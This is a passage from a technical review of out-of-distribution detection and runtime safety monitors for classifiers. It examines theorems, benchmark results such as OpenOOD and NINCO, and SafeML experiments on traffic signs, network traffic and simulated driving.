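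Convexity means that every point between two in-scope points is also in scope. The learner accepts everything inside the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains the training examples. For one feature, this is the range between the smallest and largest values, and 39 examples give an expected false alarm rate of at most 5%. In two dimensions, the method fails if nearly all in-scope inputs lie exactly on a circle. The hull of any finite sample touches the circle only at the sampled points, so the detector flags almost every new input. Requiring P to have a density excludes this case, but not distributions concentrated very close to the circle, which can require arbitrarily many examples.

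Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data have helpful properties of this kind. This is plausible, but the theorems don't show that any particular dataset has them.

### Do common detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the problem lies in what most detectors measure. A classifier's features show whether an input looks atypical to the network, and its logits show whether the network is unsure between the known classes. Neither is the same as whether the input comes from another distribution. (*Position* (2025), the conference version, has a narrower title that names only supervised classifiers.)

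For example, a network can learn to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks without learning what distinguishes dogs from cats. When a network trained on those three classes was shown dogs, the Mahalanobis distance detected them with an AUROC of only 0.537. Detectors that use logits have a different problem. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the classifier's output is rightly uncertain even though the photographs are in-distribution. Logit-based detectors separated these photographs from pictures of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

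Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, the "oracle", directly on in-distribution and OOD features to find out how much of the error comes from the features themselves. Even the oracle could not fully separate difficult datasets, and they call the remaining error irreducible. This seems too strong, since a nonlinear classifier or an earlier layer of the network might separate the inputs better. They show more convincingly that the most useful feature directions depend on the OOD dataset. Using only the best directions for a given dataset improved the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by over 10 percentage points on average, but the best directions for one dataset made detection worse on others, so developers who do not know Q cannot choose the right ones.

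They also argue that ensembles and other model-uncertainty methods measure the wrong thing. More in-distribution data leaves less doubt about which model is correct, so the disagreement these methods measure shrinks on all inputs, even though unfamiliar inputs are no rarer. In an experiment with three classes, detection got worse as the training set grew.

A related problem is that a less accurate density model can be better at detecting inputs from Q. Suppose P and Q are normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and 2. The exact density of P is equally low for very low and very high values, and using it to detect Q gives an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, with its mean far below zero, assigns low density only to high values and gives 0.92, the best possible result. But if Q had a mean of −2, the exact model would still give 0.86 and the wrong one only 0.08. The example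 therefore supports accurate density models as a cautious choice when Q is unknown as much as it counts against them.

In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) partly agrees with the critique. In 19 settings, a linear classifier trained with OOD labels separated familiar inputs from OOD ones with AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such labels matched it. But some apparent failures come from faulty tests. One detector scored an AUROC of 0.326 on memos in a document benchmark, well below chance, because its training data included memos and it correctly treated them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the model, the score was 0.911.

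Larger models have not removed the problem. Li and colleagues still found over 5% error in the oracle's AUROC with a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data. On *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a newer benchmark, every detector based on a supervised classifier accepted most OOD images when set to accept 95% of normal ones, even with stronger networks.

The critique shows that common scores are proxies with no general guarantee. Replacing one score with another cannot provide a guarantee against every Q either, by the theorem of Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath. A proxy can still be useful, but how well it works for a particular application has to be tested.

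### What outlier examples make provable

With a representative sample from Q, detection becomes ordinary two-class classification. Suppose a detector flags 900 of 1,000 outliers that its developers kept out of training. Its detection rate on that kind of outlier is about 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 88% to 92%. If at least 80% of the out-of-scope inputs in use come from the same distribution, the detector will catch at least about 72% of all out-of-scope inputs, even if it misses every one that comes from elsewhere. The weak point is the 80% figure, which the developers have to justify by other means.

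Outlier examples can also correct a density model. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath trained a model on pictures of clothing, and it gave handwritten digits higher densities than clothing so consistently that the AUROC was 0.097. When they also trained it to lower the density of digits, the AUROC rose to 1.000, and its average log-likelihood on clothing fell only from −1550 to −1562. The model could therefore distinguish digits from clothing, but ordinary training had not taught it to.

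That experiment used the same kind of outlier in training and testing, but Li and colleagues used different kinds. They trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines and added an "unseen" class with pictures of cups and skyscrapers. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to the unseen class, but it often failed on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups. *AP-OOD* (2026) notes that fully representative outliers are hard to find.

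Outlier exposure can also make a classifier less accurate on the classes it knows. When Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with it, detection improved for most new classes, but accuracy on altered pictures of the known classes fell by over 10%. The training had lowered the network's confidence on a wide range of unusual pictures, including some it could otherwise have classified correctly.

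## Benchmark experiments on single-input detectors

No detector works for every kind of unfamiliar input, so researchers compare detectors on particular kinds. They train a classifier on one dataset, treat a second dataset as out-of-scope, and measure how well each detector's scores separate the two. Hendrycks and Gimpel popularized this design along with their softmax baseline. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, earlier studies of anomaly detection for deep classifiers often used poor or proprietary data. Reusing public datasets made the experiments easy to repeat.

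### How a benchmark is built

OpenOOD v1.5, by Zhang and colleagues, contains four such benchmarks. For the one based on CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-18 network on the 50,000 training pictures, used 1,000 of the 10,000 test pictures for tuning and kept the other 9,000 as in-scope test pictures. The "near" out-of-scope pictures, from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, show objects of other classes, such as bottles and apples, and the "far" ones show handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and places. Zhang and colleagues removed about 2,500 pictures that overlapped with the CIFAR classes. They then computed each detector's AUROC on each out-of-scope dataset, averaged it within the near and far groups, and repeated the experiment with three separately trained networks.

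The 1,000 classes of ImageNet are too varied for a split by meaning, so Zhang and colleagues labelled datasets near or far by how well existing detectors did on them. Papers such as *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still use this split. Worse detector performance on the near group is therefore expected for ImageNet, but it is a real finding for CIFAR-10.

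Some earlier comparisons overstated how well detectors performed. The original studies of ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector tuned their settings on the same OOD datasets used for testing. In the first version of OpenOOD, some classes appeared among both the training outliers and the test outliers, which made detection an ordinary classification task. Some popular test sets also had visible image artifacts that made them easier to detect. OpenOOD version 1.5 separates the classes used for training, tuning and testing, and excludes images with artifacts.

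Even in a careful benchmark, a detector may be reacting partly to a different style of photograph, because two datasets usually differ in their sources as well as their classes. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* suggests withholding some classes of a single dataset from training and using them as the out-of-scope data. This avoids the problem but leaves fewer classes for both training and out-of-scope testing. As with any test on collected outliers, the result holds only for the kinds of input tested.

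### Results on near and far data

The table shows AUROCs from OpenOOD v1.5 for detectors that leave the classifier's training unchanged. The ImageNet results are for a ResNet50. ReAct and ASH are newer methods that modify the network's last features before computing an energy score. ReAct caps unusually high values.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
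| Maximum softmax probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| k nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ReAct | 0.871 | 0.904 | 0.774 | 0.937 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

ASH is the best of these detectors on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. The nearest-neighbour detector is the best on CIFAR-10 but does worse than the softmax baseline on near ImageNet data. Zhang and colleagues found no method that was best on all their benchmarks.

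Newer methods improved far detection much more than near detection. On ImageNet, ASH's AUROC is 0.105 higher than softmax's on far data but only 0.022 higher on near data. Changing how the classifier was trained helped more with near data. Zhang and colleagues used a network trained with AugMix, which adds altered versions of the training images. This raised ASH's near AUROC by a further 0.040 to 0.822, the best result in their study.

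Training with sample outliers also helped, mainly when the test outliers resembled them. With a CIFAR-100 classifier, outlier exposure scored 0.883 on near data, compared with 0.803 for softmax. The training outliers were similar to Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near datasets. On far data, outlier exposure scored 0.814, slightly below the 0.824 for nearest neighbours, a method that needs no outliers.

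The ranking also depends on the network. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports results for Swin-T, a transformer network, on the same five ImageNet test sets. ASH averaged an AUROC of 0.454, worse than guessing, while the softmax baseline averaged 0.825. The paper's own detector reduced the average FPR@95 from 57.9% for softmax to 39.2%, although nearest neighbours did better on textures.

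*Fi-ImageNet-1k* makes a broader comparison of 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a much stronger classifier. Seven detectors came first on at least one of the 15 test sets. A Mahalanobis detector that first scales all feature vectors to length 1 came first most often, on seven sets, although the plain Mahalanobis distance had the worst ImageNet results in the table above. A developer who picked a detector from a leaderboard without testing it on their own classifier could easily choose one that performs worse than softmax.

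### Density models and house numbers

One of the field's best-known negative results is that deep generative models tend to assign a higher density to pictures of house numbers than to their own training pictures. Nalisnick and colleagues reported this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) for models trained on CIFAR-10.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a picture consists of 3,072 independent numbers, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the training data. Apart from a constant, the log-density of a picture is then −½ Σ xᵢ², which averages −1,536 on the training data. For foreign pictures with less contrast, whose numbers have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5, it averages −384. These pictures get a much higher density because they are closer to the centre of the distribution, where there are almost no training pictures.

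Nalisnick and colleagues proved that the house-number problem persists in one version of Glow, a model that transforms pictures into a simple distribution. In this version, the transformation changes volumes by the same factor everywhere. The proof holds for a wide class of simple distributions and for any values of the model's parameters, so more training would not fix the problem. The researchers concluded that their models seemed to capture low-level image statistics more than content.

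They did not give up on generative models, and pointed to other scores and training methods that detected foreign pictures better. The likelihood ratios described earlier are one such approach. But Zhang and colleagues left generative detectors out of OpenOOD v1.5, saying that these had not yet been shown to work on datasets the size of ImageNet and were generally less competitive.

### In-scope objects in the "outside" pictures

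Benchmarks also rely on their out-of-scope pictures really being out of scope. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) checked this for ImageNet using 400 random pictures from each common test set, counting a picture as in-scope if it showed an object from any ImageNet class, even in the background.

| Test set | Share of pictures with an in-scope object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
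| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some mistakes came from the choice of classes. For example, Places included "hayfield", although "hay" is an ImageNet class. Others came from individual pictures, such as a zebra in the texture class "striped".

A detector that correctly accepts these pictures is marked wrong. On Species, more than 85% of one strong detector's apparent misses contained in-scope objects. Here and below, the miss rate is the share of out-of-scope pictures that a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of normal ones. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the pictures with in-scope objects from Species, the measured miss rate fell by about 26 percentage points for softmax and 33 for the Mahalanobis distance. The original test set had therefore overstated both detectors' miss rates and hidden part of the difference between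 them.

Contamination can also let a detector's mistakes improve its score. A detector that accepted 95% of all pictures with in-scope objects would have a measured miss rate of at least 57% on Places. Yet *Fi-ImageNet-1k* reports a miss rate of only 25.3% for its best detector. If the 400 pictures are representative, that detector must have flagged more than half of the pictures with in-scope objects, compared with 5% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. Presumably many of the objects are small or in the background. Readers can't tell how much of such a score is due to good detection. SSB-hard, with its 41.6%, is one of the two near datasets in OpenOOD v1.5's ImageNet benchmark, so the near results in the earlier table have the same problem.

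Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement called NINCO, with 5,879 pictures in 64 classes, and checked every picture for in-scope objects. Even on this cleaner set, only two kinds of detector beat softmax fairly reliably across the networks they tested. One used cosine similarity between features, and the other used the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole.

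Because NINCO is divided into classes, it also shows failures on individual classes that an average can hide. A Mahalanobis detector on a pretrained vision transformer had the lowest average miss rate, but it missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier often classified as sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which look like bagels. A similar network trained with a fur seal class identified 92% of the fur seals, so it was possible to recognize them.

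The same study included 17 "unit tests" using simple artificial images that any detector should flag, and many detectors failed. On one ConvNeXt network, the Mahalanobis detector accepted every all-black, all-white and all-grey image, while the softmax detector flagged them all. Three feature-based detectors that did well on natural photographs, including the relative Mahalanobis distance, each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. A covered or broken camera can produce a black image, so in a car this weakness could matter more than a difference of a few points in AUROC.

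Designers of later test sets paid more attention to where the pictures come from. According to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), ImageNet-OOD has 31,807 checked pictures in 637 classes, all taken from the larger ImageNet collection to keep differences in style small. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* uses pictures from ImageNet's own validation set. Other researchers had re-examined all 50,000 validation pictures and left 2,597 without a class. Annotators then identified 655 of these as clearly showing something outside the 1,000 classes. They found a valid ImageNet object in another 962 and could not settle the remaining 980.

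The 655 pictures are very hard to detect. With EVA02-L, the best detector missed 65.0% of them, compared with 16.9% on NINCO and 1.2% on the iNaturalist plants. The sample is small, but its margin of error is below 4 points. Detectors may do better on other test sets because they benefit from differences in source, which are absent here. These pictures had also misled the people who first labelled ImageNet, so they may be unusually hard. Both factors probably contribute, but the experiment cannot separate their effects.

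### Foreign inputs and wrong answers

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested softmax scores on two tasks: distinguishing correct from incorrect classifications, and distinguishing in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs. Most later benchmarks measured only out-of-distribution detection, although safety engineers usually care more about detecting incorrect classifications. Guérin and colleagues tested whether success at one task implies success at the other.

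The experiments used three image datasets as in-scope data and paired each with nine out-of-scope sets. Three of these sets contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated pictures, and three contained pictures altered to fool the classifier. With two networks, this gave 54 scenarios. The experiments first simulated a perfect OOD detector, which is easy because the origin of every picture is known, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it caught.

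Even when the test included pictures from new classes, which the classifier always gets wrong, the median share of errors caught was below 93%. The missed errors were on familiar pictures. With altered pictures the share was lower, and many of the alarms were for pictures the classifier had got right.

The 93% would probably be much lower in use, because that figure depends on how common foreign pictures are. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of familiar pictures and always wrong on foreign ones, which belong to new classes. In a test with 10,000 pictures of each kind, it makes 500 errors on familiar pictures and 10,000 on foreign ones, so a perfect OOD detector catches 95% of all errors. If only 100 of the pictures are foreign and the 10,000 familiar ones stay the same, the detector catches 100 of 600 errors, or 17%.

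Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors. The rankings by OOD detection and by error detection differed. For example, a monitor that draws boxes around the training features caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at detecting OOD images. One weakness of the comparison is that they chose the thresholds for the other five monitors that worked best on the test data, which developers cannot do in advance.

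They also found that removing misclassified training pictures before fitting the box monitor raised the average share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision. Their ResNet misclassified 127 of its 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, and a monitor fitted to all 50,000 treats those 127 as normal.

*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set thresholds, also evaluates monitors by the errors they catch. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies monitors to camera-based aircraft landing, describes OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for error detection.

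OOD detection can still be useful, even though the argument for judging monitors by errors is strong. If a classifier gets a Chinese sign right, an alarm counts as a mistake under the error criterion. The car's developers may still want the alarm, because they never tested the classifier on Chinese signs and don't know how often it will be right. Error detection also has to be measured on labelled examples, so its performance can't be measured on kinds of input that nobody collected.

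In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021), Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues measured both OOD detection and the effect on the whole system. They used German traffic signs and CIFAR-10 as in-scope data and built 79 test sets with new classes, noise, severe image faults, weather effects and deliberate attacks. They tested three monitors on a small network with about 100,000 parameters. One reconstructed the input, one drew boxes around features, and the third was ODIN. None was tuned on out-of-scope data.

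The main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect monitor, 0 for random guessing and −1 for a monitor that is always wrong. With German signs as familiar and Belgian signs as foreign, the reconstruction monitor scored 0.01, the box monitor 0.23 and ODIN 0.03. This test is questionable because many Belgian signs look like German ones, so there is little reason to flag them. But the scores were also low when the foreign pictures were the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, at 0.05, 0.15 and 0.07 respectively.

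Results on weather were erratic. The reconstruction monitor scored 0.81 on German signs in heavy snow and −0.28 on the same signs in heavy fog. Ferreira and colleagues found no significant difference among the three monitors and concluded that they were no more accurate than random ones.

The paper's false alarm rates are harder to interpret. They should be the same for snow and fog, because they should depend only on the in-scope pictures. Yet the reconstruction monitor's reported false positive rate jumps from 0% to 93%, while its false negative rate stays at 29%. The weather results therefore seem to treat in-scope pictures as the positive class, contrary to the paper's definitions. If so, the monitor's false alarm rate is actually 29%. The MCC would not be affected, because it is the same whichever class is positive.

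These results look much worse than those from OpenOOD, partly because the classifier was so small. Another likely reason is that AUROC measures how well the scores rank inputs across all thresholds, whereas Ferreira and colleagues had to choose one. For ODIN, they set the threshold at the lowest confidence it gave on the training data, which is very permissive. Their study is better evidence that a monitor can fail because of its threshold than that all monitors are useless.

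### What unnecessary rejections cost

A monitor can also make a system worse by rejecting correct answers. Ferreira and colleagues' classifier alone had an MCC of 0.96 on in-scope German signs. Adding a monitor that cancelled suspicious classifications lowered this to 0.64 with the box monitor and about 0.5 with the other two. On CIFAR-10, the MCC fell from 0.74 to 0.64 with the best monitor.

Rejecting shifted inputs can discard even more correct answers. When Guérin and colleagues brightened photographs in steps, the classifier was still right on 80.4% of them at the first step. Given 10,000 of these photographs, a perfect detector of brightened pictures would reject them all, discarding 8,040 correct answers to prevent 1,960 errors. At the next step, where accuracy was 55.2%, it would discard 5,520 to prevent 4,480. Whether either trade is worthwhile depends on what happens after a rejection.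 Needlessly asking a driver to look at the road does much less harm than a needless emergency stop on a motorway.

Zhang and colleagues measured how such shifts affect real detectors. They added corrupted pictures, drawings and other unusual renderings, and newly collected photographs of ImageNet's classes to the in-scope test data, and counted every alarm on them as false. Most detectors' near AUROC fell by more than 10 percentage points. Softmax's AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.608 on near data and from 0.852 to 0.723 on far data. A method that sorts the classes into groups had the smallest drop, from 0.729 to 0.662.

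This test probably overstates the harm from alarms on shifted pictures. The classifier's accuracy fell from 76.2% on the original in-scope pictures to 54.4% on the larger set, so it must have got many of the added pictures wrong, and an alarm on one of those would have prevented an error. To measure the harm, researchers would have to count separately the alarms on shifted pictures that the classifier got right.

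### Large pretrained models

For CLIP and other models pretrained on huge collections, "outside" means outside the user's list of classes. DINOv3, one of the networks tested in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, learned from about 1.7 billion images before anyone added an ImageNet classifier, and those images probably included doughnuts and fur seals. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) treats ten ImageNet classes as in-scope and 20 similar ones as outside, then repeats the experiment with the roles reversed.

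If the training data are undisclosed, researchers can't check whether an "unfamiliar" test input was in them. Such overlap can badly distort a result. Balachandran's document detector scored below chance because its training data included the memos it was supposed to flag. But prior exposure does not always matter. Bitterwolf and colleagues found no substantial difference in how much pretraining on the larger ImageNet collection helped with NINCO classes that also occur in that collection and those that don't.

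Pretraining often improves detection, but the benefit depends on the kind of pretraining. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a classifier built on DINOv2 features beat an ordinary ImageNet classifier of the same architecture in every comparison. CLIP, used without further training, was much better on far data but not clearly better on near data. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that CLIP used this way performed worse than ordinary ImageNet classifiers on NINCO. Some of the most accurate pretrained networks they tested were surprisingly poor at detection.

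More recent detectors based on CLIP still detect far inputs better than near ones. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.967 on textures but 0.842 on NINCO, with ImageNet as the in-scope data. With CIFAR-10 as the in-scope data, its detector separates handwritten digits perfectly and reaches an AUROC of 0.918 on CIFAR-100.

An experiment in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* helps explain the difficulty. It tested eight vision-language models on the 655 pictures from ImageNet's validation set and varied only the list of outside concepts given to the detector.

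| Outside concepts given to the detector | Average miss rate | Miss rate of the best model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 71.8% |
| Words from a general dictionary | 74.6% | 68.9% |
| 20 close relatives of each ImageNet class, written by a language model | 58.6% | 51.3% |
| The correct names of the outside objects | 13.8% | 6.0% |

The last row is not a usable detector, because it requires knowing in advance which inputs will appear. But it shows that the models could distinguish most of the pictures from the known classes when given the right words. They had lacked a list that included the Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet's annotators had labelled as an electric ray. For a sign classifier, an official catalogue of foreign signs could supply much of such a list, but it would not include homemade signs.

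Most of this evidence comes from image classification. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested softmax on text and speech, but OpenOOD v1.5 covers only images, with language tasks planned for a later version. The same experiments apply to a language model that sorts customer emails into ten categories, because it also has a list of classes. A general-purpose chatbot has no such list, so its developers would have to write down which requests are within its scope before anyone could measure how well a detector finds inputs outside it.

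## Experiments on SafeML and other batch comparisons

The evidence for SafeML comes from small studies, nearly all by its own developers. Each uses different data and a different measure of success, and there is no shared benchmark like OpenOOD. Most test whether a classifier makes more errors as the statistical distance grows, since no theorem establishes this link. Fewer test whether the monitor would raise an alarm at the right time.

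### Synthetic data and network attacks

Aslansefat and colleagues started with three synthetic datasets, each with two features and two classes. They trained five classifiers on each dataset, estimated each classifier's accuracy from the distances, and compared the estimate with the classifier's lowest accuracy in ten rounds of cross-validation. The table shows the results for the XOR pattern, which a linear classifier cannot learn.

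| Classifier | Lowest true accuracy | Estimate from KS | Estimate from Wasserstein | Estimate from Anderson-Darling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant | 0.508 | 0.772 | 0.755 | 0.903 |
| Decision tree | 0.987 | 0.928 | 0.925 | 0.988 |
| k nearest neighbours | 0.975 | 0.931 | 0.959 | 0.993 |
| Support vector machine | 0.979 | 0.931 | 0.958 | 0.993 |
| Random forest | 0.996 | 0.930 | 0.958 | 0.993 |

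All three distances correctly gave the linear classifier the lowest estimate, but the estimates were far too high for a classifier that did little better than guessing. The worst, 0.986, came from a combination of Wasserstein and Anderson-Darling. The estimates for the other four classifiers were closer, but always reporting 0.98 would have been more accurate than using KS or Wasserstein on all four. On the two other datasets, the estimates for the linear classifier were off by 0.09 to 0.53, depending on the distance.

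This experiment also had no shift, because the training and validation data came from the same dataset. The distances presumably differed between classifiers because each sorted the points into predicted classes differently. The experiment therefore tested whether SafeML can detect a badly fitting model, which developers can do more easily with labelled test data.

The same problem affects most of the experiments on CICIDS2017, a dataset of simulated network traffic with recorded attacks. Aslansefat and colleagues split the data at random 100 times, using 70% to build the classifier and the rest to compare distance with accuracy. Kuiper and Wasserstein performed best on one day's denial-of-service attacks. KS, Kuiper and Wasserstein did better than the other measures on another day's web attacks, but their results varied considerably between splits. A random split gives both parts the same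 distribution, so these results are weak evidence of how the measures would perform on traffic from a different network.

They also report correlations between the distances and the class numbers of the traffic, with p-values of zero. But the class numbers are only codes for types of traffic, so numbering the types in another order would change the correlations.

A small demonstration in the same paper is closer to the intended use. Aslansefat and colleagues took 1,500 records of one traffic class as a reference and moved a window of the same size through the rest of the day's records. Most of the other classes clearly changed the average distance when they appeared. One class hardly changed it, and another had too few records to affect a window of that size.

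### Traffic signs and street scenes

For SafeML II, Aslansefat and colleagues trained a network on GTSRB that classified 98.0% of the test pictures correctly. They looked most closely at the 60 km/h sign, for which the network got 435 of 450 test pictures right. The pixel-by-pixel Wasserstein distances were largest in the middle of the picture, and filtering by p-value removed much of the difference in the background. This may help explain the 15 errors, but the researchers needed the correct labels to know which pictures to examine.

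They also compared SafeML II's accuracy estimates with a lower confidence bound that Kläs and Sembach had proposed, using five of the 43 sign classes. Wasserstein came closest to the true accuracy for three classes, Anderson-Darling for one and the confidence bound for one. This is a weak test, because the purpose of a lower bound is to stay below the true accuracy. For 435 correct pictures out of 450, the bound would be about 92.6%, compared with a measured accuracy of 96.7%. The bound also uses only old test results, so it cannot respond to a shift in new inputs. (The paper gives its confidence level as 99.99%, but the z-score of 3.29 corresponds to 99.9%.)

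Without the p-value filter, the Wasserstein distance did not follow the changes in accuracy on traffic signs. Aslansefat and colleagues acknowledge that the first version of SafeML does not always work.

Bergler, Tavakoli Kolagari and Lundqvist, in *Case study on the use of the SafeML approach*, tested the method on nuImages, a collection of 93,000 annotated street scenes. Tavakoli Kolagari also co-wrote the original SafeML paper. They cut out the marked objects, such as pedestrians, vehicles and barriers, and trained a network to sort them into 23 classes. The network reached 99.7% accuracy after training and averaged 91.1% on the test pictures. They then compared each class's test accuracy with the distance between its training and test pictures.

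Bergler and colleagues report a correlation for all five distances but give no coefficients. The barrier class has the lowest accuracy, 76%, and unusually large distances. The researchers attribute both to the variety of barriers in the pictures and suggest splitting the class. The other classes have accuracies between 86% and 98%, so the barrier class may account for much of the correlation. Comparing classes also doesn't show what happens to a given class when conditions change. The program was too slow to run in real time, and the researchers didn't set thresholds or test any other method.

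### Simulated driving

The most detailed SafeML experiment used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. For *Keep your Distance*, Farhad and colleagues had the simulator's autopilot drive in three styles. The safe driver stayed 30% below the speed limit and obeyed all traffic signs. The moderate driver drove at the limit and ignored half of the signs, and the dangerous driver exceeded the limit by 30%, ignored every sign and kept no distance from other cars. Farhad and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on these data, then measured how far the correctly and incorrectly classified inputs were from the training data.

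| Classifier | Mean KS distance, correct inputs | Mean KS distance, incorrect inputs |
|---|---|---|
| k nearest neighbours | 0.019 | 0.083 |
| Random forest | 0.034 | 0.107 |
| LSTM, a network for sequences | 0.058 | 0.177 |

The incorrect inputs were three to four times as far away, and the other distances gave similar ratios. There were far more correct inputs, and a small sample tends to have a larger KS distance by chance. Farhad and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with equal numbers of each, and the incorrect inputs were still further away. This is fairly good evidence that distance and error are linked, at least in this simulator.

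This is weaker evidence for a monitor. Sorting the inputs by whether the classifier was right requires correct labels, which are unavailable during operation, and a real buffer mixes inputs classified correctly and incorrectly. The distances are also small compared with chance variation. Farhad and colleagues chose a buffer of 120 inputs, but even 120 independent inputs drawn from the training distribution have an average KS distance of about 0.08 from it, so a true distance of 0.083 would be hard to detect.

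Farhad and colleagues tested the alarms using the nearest-neighbour classifier and batches of 120 frames. They counted an alarm as a detection if the classifier got every frame in the batch wrong, and as a false alarm if it got at least 80% right. They didn't count batches in between. By this standard, a drop in accuracy from 95% to 80% would need no alarm, which seems too lenient for a car.

For the moderate driver, they found a suitable threshold for every distance except KS, which the original paper had called the most effective. For the dangerous driver, they describe the balance between detections and false alarms as "exceptionally worse". Results were similar in two other simulated towns. It is concerning that the monitor works worst for the most dangerous driving, though the three driving styles were meant only to supply labelled data, not to model risk realistically.

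Entirely wrong batches occur naturally only if successive frames depend so strongly on each other that errors come in long runs, for example because the car is in an unusual situation for several seconds. If a classifier were right 80% of the time and its errors were independent, the probability of 120 errors in a row would be about 1 in 10^84. The power analysis behind the buffer size assumes independence, so it is too optimistic.

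The same paper includes a test on traffic signs. The network was 99.73% accurate, which left few errors to study, so Farhad and colleagues removed one sign class from the training data. This reduced accuracy to 97.5%. They could completely separate the correctly and incorrectly classified pictures using features from the network's last layer and a suitable threshold.

If accuracy on the other classes stayed the same, the left-out class accounts for about 90% of the errors. The "incorrect" batches therefore consisted mostly of one kind of sign, while the reference was a random mixture of all the training classes. A batch of only correctly classified stop signs might be just as far from that mixture. The experiment would have needed batches of a single known class to rule this out.

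### Does the calibration carry over to new changes?

In their 2023 paper, Farhad and colleagues tested SCUE, which converts a distance into an estimated error rate, on batches of 50 traffic-sign pictures. The classifier was 99.6% accurate on clean validation pictures and about 64% accurate on the corrupted test set. SCUE worked better with network features than with pixels, which only slightly separated the correctly classified pictures from the misclassified ones.

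SCUE was calibrated on images with fog and frost and then tested on three sets of images. One had fog and frost again, one had frost and snow, and one had motion blur and defocus blur. The monitor rejected a batch if its estimated error rate was above 50%. A rejection counted as false if the actual error rate was below 50%.

| Distance | Fog and frost: false rejections / missed batches | Frost and snow | Two kinds of blur |
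|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0 of 11 / 1 | 7 of 14 / 3 | 5 of 13 / 0 |
| Cramér-von Mises | 3 of 9 / 2 | 6 of 12 / 2 | 7 of 15 / 0 |
| Anderson-Darling | 4 of 10 / 2 | 10 of 16 / 2 | 7 of 15 / 0 |
| Wasserstein | 7 of 14 / 2 | 13 of 20 / 1 | 8 of 16 / 0 |
| DTS | 9 of 17 / 1 | 14 of 19 / 3 | 17 of 23 / 1 |
| Epps-Singleton | 4 of 11 / 1 | 6 of 10 / 4 | 9 of 16 / 0 |

Across all six distances combined, 38% of the rejections were false on the familiar corruptions, compared with 62% on frost and snow and 54% on blur. The monitor missed few bad batches in any set. So on new corruptions the calibration mostly made the monitor too cautious, although the numbers are small.

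The results are also not quite consistent. Within each set, the number of bad batches should be the same for every distance, since it doesn't depend on the monitor. For fog and frost, the KS row implies 12 bad batches and the other rows imply 8 or 9. If there were 8, 4 of the 11 KS rejections must have been false, so the perfect score in the table is doubtful. Every batch came from a partly corrupted set of pictures, so the results do not include a false alarm rate for clean pictures.

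Farhad and colleagues also compared SCUE with the thresholds from 2022, counting a batch as bad if the classifier got more than 40% of it wrong. With KS, SCUE caught 123 bad batches, missed 15 and falsely rejected 16. The old KS threshold caught only 17, missed 97 and falsely rejected 72. The old Wasserstein threshold missed none but falsely rejected 353. They had chosen the old thresholds using a left-out sign class, and these did not work for corrupted pictures. SafeML's documentation is therefore right to leave thresholds to experts on each application.

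Even after Farhad and colleagues recalculated the thresholds, none caught more than 10 bad batches. A threshold at the right distance would have made the same decisions as SCUE, because as long as SCUE rises with distance, rejecting batches with a SCUE above 0.4 is the same as rejecting those above some fixed distance. SCUE's better result therefore comes from a better way of choosing the cut-off, and its continuous output is useful mainly when a system needs more than a yes-or-no decision.

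A demonstration by Fraunhofer IESE used out-of-scope inputs that were much less like the calibration data. The calibration set contained traffic signs with blur and fog, and the out-of-scope inputs were photographs of house numbers. Ten batches of traffic signs had SCUE values between 0 and 0.11, and ten batches of house numbers had values between 0.88 and 1.00. The two ranges do not overlap, and the high values are about right because a sign classifier has no correct answer for a house number. But traffic signs and house numbers are easy to tell apart, and ten batches of each are too few to estimate a low false alarm rate.

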